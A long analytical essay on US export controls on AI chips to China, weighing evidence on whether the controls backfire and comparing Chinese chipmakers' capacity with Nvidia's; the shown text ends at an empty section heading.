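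The backfire argument is mainly about Chinese suppliers. When Alibaba cannot buy from Nvidia, Alibaba loses an input and Huawei may gain a customer. But Huawei also loses inputs, because the United States keeps it from using TSMC's factories and the best memory. SMIC and Chinese memory makers may then gain while Huawei suffers. The net effect on Chinese AI chips depends on both the gains and the losses, and a study of firms on the Entity List cannot measure that total.

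The most detailed evidence on suppliers comes from an older control. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the seller knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before the final version. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the other 18.

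The firms that lost access cut their imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% and from the whole world by 55.4%. They increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% relative to the comparison firms. Private companies accounted for most of the response, so state-owned firms following orders cannot explain it.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patents in other fields did not rise significantly, but their patents related to the controlled products increased by 361%. The percentage is so large partly because they had filed few such patents before. The increase is about 0.07 patents per supplier each year, so 100 suppliers that together once filed about two such patents a year would now file about nine.

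This is the strongest statistical evidence for the backfire argument, but it has several weaknesses. When the researchers matched firms more closely, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. Their records of who supplied whom began in 2014, so they had to assume that the same relationships existed years earlier. Officials also chose which 18 products to remove based on each product's military value, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so firms that used those products may already have differed from the others.

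China's own policy may also explain some of the extra patents. Its national science plan came out in 2006, a year before the American rule, and Chinese officials may have given the most money to technologies that American officials also considered important. The researchers checked for differences in state ownership, industry concentration and trade policy, but those checks would not fully capture such spending.

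Even if the estimates are right, patents are several steps away from working products. Liu and colleagues found that the restricted firms' sales fell by 3.4%, and they leave open whether the extra innovation raised productivity much. Under the 2007 rule, China could also still buy most machines for making replacements. Today's equipment controls make that much harder.

### What these methods cannot see

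All of these studies compare some Chinese firms with others, so they miss any effect that all firms share. If fear of the United States leads Beijing to subsidise the whole chip industry, restricted and unrestricted firms both grow, and the comparison shows no difference. That is close to what Shivakumar and colleagues say happened, so a finding that listing hurts individual firms does not refute their account.

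Other policies changed at the same time. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. If the same firms also faced export controls, researchers studying those years could mistake the effect of the tariffs for that of the controls. American companies were also sharing less technology with China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, with no significant decline in applications by Chinese inventors at home.

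For a while, Chinese factories could also buy machines from other countries, which was simpler than inventing their own. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products from January 2017 to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by 21% because of the controls, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

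By contrast, after 2007 Chinese firms could not replace the lost American goods elsewhere. Easy access to Dutch and Japanese machines probably reduced the pressure on Chinese factories to use domestic ones. Tighter allied controls would remove that alternative, which could slow Chinese chip production now and give Chinese toolmakers more customers later. But the trade categories are broad and include machines that China was still allowed to buy, so some of the increase may come from its expansion of mature chip production.

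Chinese developers may also have turned to software that no foreign company can withdraw. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

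The researchers used a crude method, guessing each user's country from the time of day. They counted all activity before early evening on GitHub's clock as Chinese, but that period would include much of the working day in India and Europe. Also, one of the four announcements was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. The result fits the idea that controls encourage self-reliance in software, but it is too uncertain to add much evidence.

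### Cotton, satellites and rare earths

A few countries have lost access to foreign goods for long enough to show the effect on their own industries. The best-known case is French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars. In a 2018 study that Liu and colleagues cite, the economist Réka Juhász compared parts of the French Empire where trade with Britain became much harder with parts where it remained easier. The regions better protected from British competition expanded mechanised spinning more and were still more industrialised decades later.

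In the French case, a temporary interruption in trade did create a lasting industry. However, the French lost access only to the finished product, British yarn. Britain also banned the export of spinning machines, but French workshops could already build them. The closest modern equivalent would be a ban on Nvidia's chips that left China free to buy any lithography machine. China's position today is less favourable, because its chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines and do not yet have substitutes for them.

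American satellite rules had a different result. A 1998 law placed commercial satellites under the same strict controls as weapons from March 1999. American companies had helped China investigate rocket failures, and officials feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. A European manufacturer then began selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share over the following years, although the collapse of the telecom boom also reduced demand for satellites. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013 but kept the ban on China.

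The main winner in that case was an ally, so the case is a better comparison for chipmaking equipment than for AI chips. Bonnet and colleagues found that European and Japanese toolmakers could replace some American sales. No European or Japanese company, however, sells a close substitute for an Nvidia chip. The foreign direct product rule is also meant to stop allied companies that use American technology from filling the gap.

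In the third episode, China was the one restricting exports. In 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Laura Alfaro and colleagues, which found that the cuts led to new supplies and more innovation in the industries outside China that relied on the metals. Manufacturers learned to use less of the metals, and mines opened or reopened in Australia and the United States.

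Yet the rest of the world did not become independent of Chinese rare earths. Prices collapsed after 2011, the owner of the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015, and China ended its export quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Foreign carmakers ran short of magnets soon after China imposed new export licence requirements in April 2025.

This history partly supports Huang's case for selling, because renewed access to cheap Chinese supplies helped undo the effort to replace them. But Western manufacturers were free to choose the cheapest supplier, and their governments did little at the time to protect the new mines. The Chinese government subsidises its chipmakers and can tell large companies to buy from them, so cheaper or better American chips would have the same effect only if the government allowed it.

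## What China did when sales were allowed again

The United States reopened sales to China of two Nvidia chips it had blocked, the H20 in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December. President Trump said the H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Chinese companies placed very large orders with Nvidia, but the Chinese government let in few of the chips.

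### The H20 comes back

Demand for the H20 was strong before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, reports that Chinese companies spent more than $16 billion on it in the first three months of that year. Nvidia had earned about $17 billion from China and Hong Kong in its whole previous financial year. Shilov thinks the companies were probably stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, so the first-quarter figure overstates their normal demand.

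After Washington allowed sales again in July, Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then questioned whether the chip had back doors, hidden features that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied this, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) reports that officials also asked Tencent and ByteDance to explain their purchases but had not ordered anyone to stop buying. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia soon stopped making the H20 and the 700,000 chips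 sat idle.

American policy was also unsettled. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the government had published no rule to put the 15% revenue deal into effect. She expected H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion that quarter if restrictions eased, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). That December, Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025) reported that the deal had never materialised. So Beijing's pressure was probably the main reason the H20 did not return, but not the only one.

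In September 2025 the Chinese regulator went from pressuring companies to ordering them to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their purchases. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). But Mo and Goh report in *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* that other companies had already turned it down for commercial reasons. The chip cost about $7,000, and a faster Nvidia card that the United States had banned was easy to find on the grey market for less than half as much.

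A month later, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and he blamed American policy, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. By then, Chinese officials were also turning away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

### The H200 gets as far as Hong Kong

Because China refused the H20, US officials looked for a chip that Beijing might accept and considered offering the more powerful H200, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Could Reopen China Market*.

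Beijing did not immediately accept the chips. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and how they would use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials also held emergency meetings. One proposal was to make companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). Nvidia, meanwhile, hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s before the Lunar New Year.

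In January 2026, when BIS opened its licensing route, Chinese officials limited H200 imports to "special" circumstances such as university research. A source told Reuters that this was "basically a ban for now". Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent won approval that month to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but that the NDRC then said nothing about H200 orders for months. Semafor reported that China banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, but did not name the models.

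The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, together 5% of the 400,000. (Tom's Hardware gives 2.5%, which seems to count only one delivery.) By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

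The US government had approved far more than that. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November 2026 how many chips had been licensed for Chinese companies. The figures below come from different sources and dates, but the number of chips delivered is far lower than the number ordered.

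| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies ordered for 2026 | About 2 million | BGR |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | The Straits Times |
| H200s in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 | CNA |
| H200s that Beijing might approve in total, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| H200s that each of several large companies received | About 10,000 | CNA |

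Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The orders for 2 million H200s were worth $54 billion, or about $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 chips, a small fraction of what Chinese companies had ordered. A sale to a Chinese customer also does not prove that the chip reached the mainland.

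The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock was equivalent to more than half of that rented compute.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had removed them from its sales forecast. Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent (Financial Express, 2026). The sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, and they had become embarrassing because Huang had just resigned over his ties to a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data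 center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The same day Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to navigate such matters "very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

H200 deliveries to China were small even before Nvidia halted shipments. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had already refused most of the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping them, low deliveries will no longer show how many H200s Beijing would have let in.

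### How Beijing rations American chips

After the United States licenses a sale of H200s, the Chinese buyer still needs approval from China's NDRC to bring them into the mainland. Observer reported in December 2025 that buyers would have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Tom's Hardware says Washington has licensed up to 100,000 chips for each large buyer, but the NDRC lets only about 10,000 into the mainland, and the rest have to stay outside, mostly in Hong Kong.

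The NDRC's guidance also depends on what the chips are for. In July 2026 officials told companies they could get limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them (inference). Chinese chips are better at inference than at training. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) that China's leading models still relied on Nvidia for training.

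Rationing imported chips by use lets the government protect its chipmakers without stopping its best AI developers. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to train its next model and 90,000 to answer users. If it can import only the 10,000 for training, it can still train the model, and Chinese chipmakers supply the other 90,000.

A cluster of 10,000 H200s could in principle repeat DeepSeek's two-month V3 training run in about 12 days. Tom's Hardware compares such a cluster to those used to train models of GPT-4's generation, but says the largest American developers now use more than 100,000 chips at once.

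A shortage of Chinese chips may explain why the NDRC relented in the summer. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but had been allocated 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but it paused a fundraising round days after the remarks appeared online. It had earlier failed several times to train a model on Huawei's chips.

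Chinese officials have also cited security as a reason to avoid Nvidia. Their worry about back doors had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to verify the location of exported chips. But security doesn't explain the rationing well, because a government that really thought Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely would be unlikely to use them for its most important training runs and reserve trusted Chinese chips for chatbots.

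Bargaining is a more plausible additional motive. Some observers thought the vague January limits were meant to give Beijing flexibility in trade talks before Trump's visit. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* reports that China accused Nvidia of breaking competition law in September 2025, the same week the regulator cancelled the RTX Pro 6000D orders, and that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to speak that Friday. The H200 was a good result if Beijing was holding out for better terms, but if better chips were all it wanted, it would have taken more of them once Washington agreed to sell.

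### What the companies wanted

Chinese companies behaved differently from their government. Before the H200 rules were final, Nvidia's top lawyer relayed Chinese companies' comments on the draft licence conditions to US officials. He testified to Congress that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits, which suggests that they did not plan to do without American chips.

In October 2026 The Indian Express reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. It put orders from all of China at more than 6 million (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). The card is designed for powerful desktop computers, but the companies want it mainly for inference, which Beijing would like Chinese chips to do.

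These orders probably exaggerate demand. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. A company that needs 50,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for 500,000. At those rates, buyers who ordered 6 million cards would receive 300,000 to 600,000.

Prices are better evidence. The new card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D but costs around $11,400, over 60% more than the price some of the same companies refused to pay a year earlier. In 2025 they hoped Washington would soon allow something better, but by late 2026 most had given up hope. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. If legal sales had met much of the demand, that price should have fallen.

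A company that buys slower Chinese chips delays its own products, while the whole country, including its competitors, benefits from a stronger Chinese chip industry. So each company may prefer Nvidia even if all of them would be safer with a domestic supplier. In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly said that free access to Nvidia would make replacing it much harder commercially. If so, an AI developer that badly wanted more chips also thought the controls had helped create a market for Chinese ones.

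Shivakumar and colleagues may be right that fear of a cutoff gave companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips, but the companies kept ordering from Nvidia.

### Would Beijing have refused anyway?

Trump predicted that American chips would take customers from Huawei. They did not, but too few reached China to show whether they would have. For the same reason, the episode provides little evidence about whether large sales would have given China a dangerous amount of compute. It shows that Washington cannot restore China's dependence on Nvidia by itself, because Beijing can keep the chips out.

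The chips that did get through suited neither side of the American debate. Beijing imported H200s to train frontier models, which defenders of the controls most want to prevent. It also reserved the mass market, which supporters of sales most want Nvidia to keep, for Chinese companies.

Defenders of the controls see the refusals as proof that China was never going to stay dependent. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) predicted in February that H200 sales would not slow the drive for self-sufficiency. But it also says China sped up this drive after the American restrictions of 2019. Critics of the controls think Beijing learned in those years not to rely on American chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, drew a similar lesson from Huang's fall in November 2026, saying that China "cannot depend on the goodwill" of American business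 leaders.

China would ration the H200 under either account, so the rationing doesn't show which is right. Its behaviour before the controls is better evidence. If Huang's figure is right, Beijing once let Nvidia supply 95% of the market, which suggests that it became much warier later. But it had few Chinese chips to offer its companies at the time. Even before the controls, it had a 70% target for domestic chips, which meant replacing a lot of imports. It may have been waiting until Chinese chips could replace them.

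Beijing also let Chinese companies rent more computing power from foreign data centres while it kept H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. An American order could end that supply, as the November 2026 rule showed. If officials had mainly feared a cutoff, they should have worried about the rentals too. They seem to have worried more about Nvidia taking sales from Chinese chipmakers at home. This somewhat supports the defenders' account, though officials may also have thought rentals easier to replace or harder to police.

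A clearer test would be how Beijing treated an AI chip as good as the H200 from a country that had never cut China off, but no such chip exists. If Beijing welcomed that chip while rationing Nvidia's, distrust of the United States would be the more likely reason for the rationing. Washington could also have guaranteed supplies for several years to see whether Beijing relaxed its limits. Instead, the sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act tried to block H200 sales, and within a year Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips.

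The next evidence may come from the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia plans to begin delivering in early 2027. Chinese officials will have to decide whether to let in a foreign chip for inference while their own companies are short of computing power. Turning it away would show that they are willing to accept a serious shortage to protect Chinese chipmakers, but not whether they were already willing before October 2022.

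## How far Chinese chipmakers can replace Nvidia

China can do without Nvidia's chips only if Chinese companies can make enough good ones. They are making more than ever, but their chips are slower than Nvidia's, and they don't have enough memory to build as many as Chinese AI developers want. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

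### Designing chips for weaker factories

China has many capable chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all have their own AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, was the only Chinese AI chip that could calculate with compact 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

But designers have to allow for what the factories can make. A chip contains one or more pieces of silicon called dies, and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone-chip dies work, each measuring 137 square millimetres. If defects are equally common on other dies, then:

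share of dies that work = 0.7^(area in square millimetres ÷ 137)

Huawei's older 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the formula gives 18% for that size. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which gives 35%. Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason, but the smaller chip is also slower. According to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), the 910C performs up to 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 12,800, compared with about 8,000 for the 950.

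In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that this drop suggests SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips. TSMC may have made most of the older chips. In 2023 and 2024, it produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through a front company in breach of the controls.

### SMIC's capacity

SMIC makes the 950 with a 7-nanometre-class process that fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

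SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* (a Maybank analyst puts it at 98%). We can infer little about AI chips from this figure, because most of that capacity is for simpler chips of 28 nanometres and above. SMIC's recent growth came mainly from power-management, industrial and car chips, says Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, in 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*.

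Analysts disagree widely about China's capacity to make advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to process 80,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects only 20,000 for all of China, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*. Morgan Stanley's figure includes processes up to 12 nanometres, which should make it larger, so the gap would be more than fourfold if both forecasts counted the same processes.

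Even 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for about 5 million AI chips a year. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. If 30% of them work, the yield Mizuho Securities estimated for the 910C, each wafer provides about 42 good dies, enough for 21 chips. Phone chips and other products take many of these wafers, and some chips fail in assembly, but the estimate suggests that something other than SMIC is the tightest limit on Huawei.

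### Lithography and the MATCH Act

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints its finest circuits by exposing the same layer several times with deep ultraviolet machines. This takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030 and expects SMIC to stay at about the 5-nanometre class until then.

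Chinese toolmakers are making progress on simpler machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment recently displayed a new lithography system and claimed that its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But the new system is "dry", and the finest deep ultraviolet work needs immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst who is optimistic about the industry, told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck.

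China therefore expands its factories largely with foreign machines. It bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than any other market, according to Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). 世界新聞網's *中芯：AI算力供不應求 2027半導體產能非常緊缺* reports that SMIC says delivery times are getting longer as factories around the world compete for the same machines.

The MATCH Act would restrict these purchases further, partly by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls. It would also limit the servicing of machines already in China, which could matter as much as the limits on new sales because lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told The Straits Times that the act could worsen China's manufacturing bottleneck.

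In November 2026, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, objected that too many limits on ASML would only speed up Chinese innovation. ASML has made a similar objection. They could be right in the long run, but a Chinese toolmaker would first have to build machines that ASML took decades to develop.

### Memory is the tightest limit

Before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

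China's main hope for making its own high-bandwidth memory is CXMT, its largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share that memory with Cambricon, Alibaba and others.

Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own brand but has not said who makes it. Even so, CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, because ordinary memory is scarce and expensive.

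Huawei has partly avoided the problem by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory, which supplies data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei reserves high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, where it supplies 4 terabytes a second.

### Packaging, networks and software

Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into a finished chip, is one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and American export controls don't cover most of the machines for the newest methods. Huawei hopes to use these methods to stack one layer of circuits on another and fit in more transistors without better lithography.

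Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not plan to stack its AI chips this way until 2030. A stacked chip works only if both layers work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips with dies of 800 square millimetres. AI chips also produce far more heat than phone chips. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack the circuits in its AI chips from 2028, using a much finer process than Huawei's.

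Huawei competes best in networking. It makes up for its weaker chips by using optical cables to link far more of them than Nvidia does. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips. But data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested, while all 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much congestion slows its system. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company presented 11 networking chips in September 2026 and admitted that it could not meet demand.

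Huawei's software, CANN, is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, but it is attracting the users it needs to improve. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised for Huawei's chips with help from Huawei engineers. Alibaba and Tencent offered the model to their cloud customers within hours, and large Chinese internet companies rushed to order Huawei's 950 chip. Each company that runs models on CANN finds faults for Huawei to fix, as proponents of the backfire argument predict. But these companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

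### One chip, then one system

The 950DT is the Huawei chip most comparable to Nvidia's best. Huawei has not published its price, so the table uses Epoch AI's assumption. The H200's price comes from the Chinese orders described earlier.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | about 15,800 | 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |
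| Price | about $20,000 | about $27,000 | about $40,000 |
| TPP per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the processing performance of Huawei's 950DT for twice the price, but the two offer about the same value for money on work that depends on memory bandwidth. Software probably makes Huawei's disadvantage larger than these specifications suggest.

Huawei competes better with Nvidia when it sells whole systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the older 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips.

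| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second on 16-bit numbers | about 307,000 trillion | about 180,000 trillion |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | about 1,230 | about 580 |
| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts |
| Price | about $8 million | about $3 million |

Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but, by SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates, uses nearly four times as much electricity, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy. China has plenty of electricity, as Huang points out. The price is a bigger problem, and Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research says smaller Chinese developers can't afford the system. Each system also needs 384 chips, which are scarce.

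### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. To compare them with Nvidia's, Epoch converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's 15,832 and multiplying by the number of chips. Huawei's 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100 (8,000 ÷ 15,832), and its 910C as 0.81.

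| Huawei chip, 2026 | Number | H100 equivalents | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 162,000 | Chinese for 240,000 chips, smuggled for 80,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 348,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 889,000 | |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, and it expects Nvidia to produce 23 million. More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in the table depends on foreign memory. If Downing is right about Chinese production, some of the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory may not appear this year either.

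Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 would amount to 650,000 H100 equivalents if all were 910Cs. Some were the weaker 910B, which has half as much silicon, so the total was probably closer to 540,000. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore growing by roughly 35% to 65% in 2026. This growth is close to the 60% in the earlier example of Chinese output under denial, but the stockpile makes it a poor guide to what Chinese suppliers can sustain.

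Other Chinese companies together ship about as many AI chips as Huawei. Chinese makers shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Huawei shipped 812,000 of them, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. In the first half of 2026, companies other than Huawei shipped about 700,000.

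Their chips vary, but if each is worth half an H100, which may be generous, they added about 420,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 and would add 700,000 in 2026 at the pace of early that year. With Huawei's chips included, China's total for 2026 would be about 1.6 million, or 7% of Nvidia's output.

### Two kinds of forecast for 2027

McGuire forecast that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2027, or 4 million on very optimistic assumptions. Even 4 million chips would have only 2% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce that year.

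Banks are much more optimistic. JPMorgan expects Chinese companies to supply 3 million AI chips in 2027 and 5 million in 2028, enough to meet about 80% of China's needs in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估2028年陸產AI晶片自供率達8成*. UBS forecasts that they will have 83% of the Chinese market in 2027.

These forecasts differ partly because McGuire compares Huawei's output with everything Nvidia makes for the world, while the banks compare Chinese supply with what Chinese companies will buy. But how much those companies plan to buy depends on what is available. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as Chinese ones in AI data centres, and thinks this was mainly because the Chinese companies could not get enough chips. If so, China could meet 80% of its "needs" and still have far less computing power than its developers would use if they could get it.

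The forecasts also differ on memory. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's chips should be about as fast as an H100 by then, so that is roughly a million chips. China could reach JPMorgan's figure of 5 million chips only if its other designers made far more than Huawei, or if many of the chips used slower or smuggled memory.

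### What buyers get

DeepSeek's experience shows how severe the shortage may be. Tom's Hardware reports that in the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected the shortage to last about three years and put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips for all of China's AI companies. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. If Liang's estimate is right, the 16,000 chips allotted to DeepSeek, which wanted 200,000, would be about 2% of Huawei's capacity.

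Liang reportedly counted four Huawei 950s as equal to one Nvidia Blackwell chip, so 16,000 Huawei chips would equal about 4,000 Blackwells. He did not explain the comparison, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. His ratio is close to the 4.5 to one implied by the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's B200. Chinese media have used a ratio of two to one, which seems too favourable to Huawei.

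By September 2026 DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Unless Huawei neglects its other customers, DeepSeek will probably have to wait well into 2027 for many of the chips. A Maybank analyst says buyers like DeepSeek already wait more than a year for the latest chips.

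### Why Chinese chips run models more than they train them

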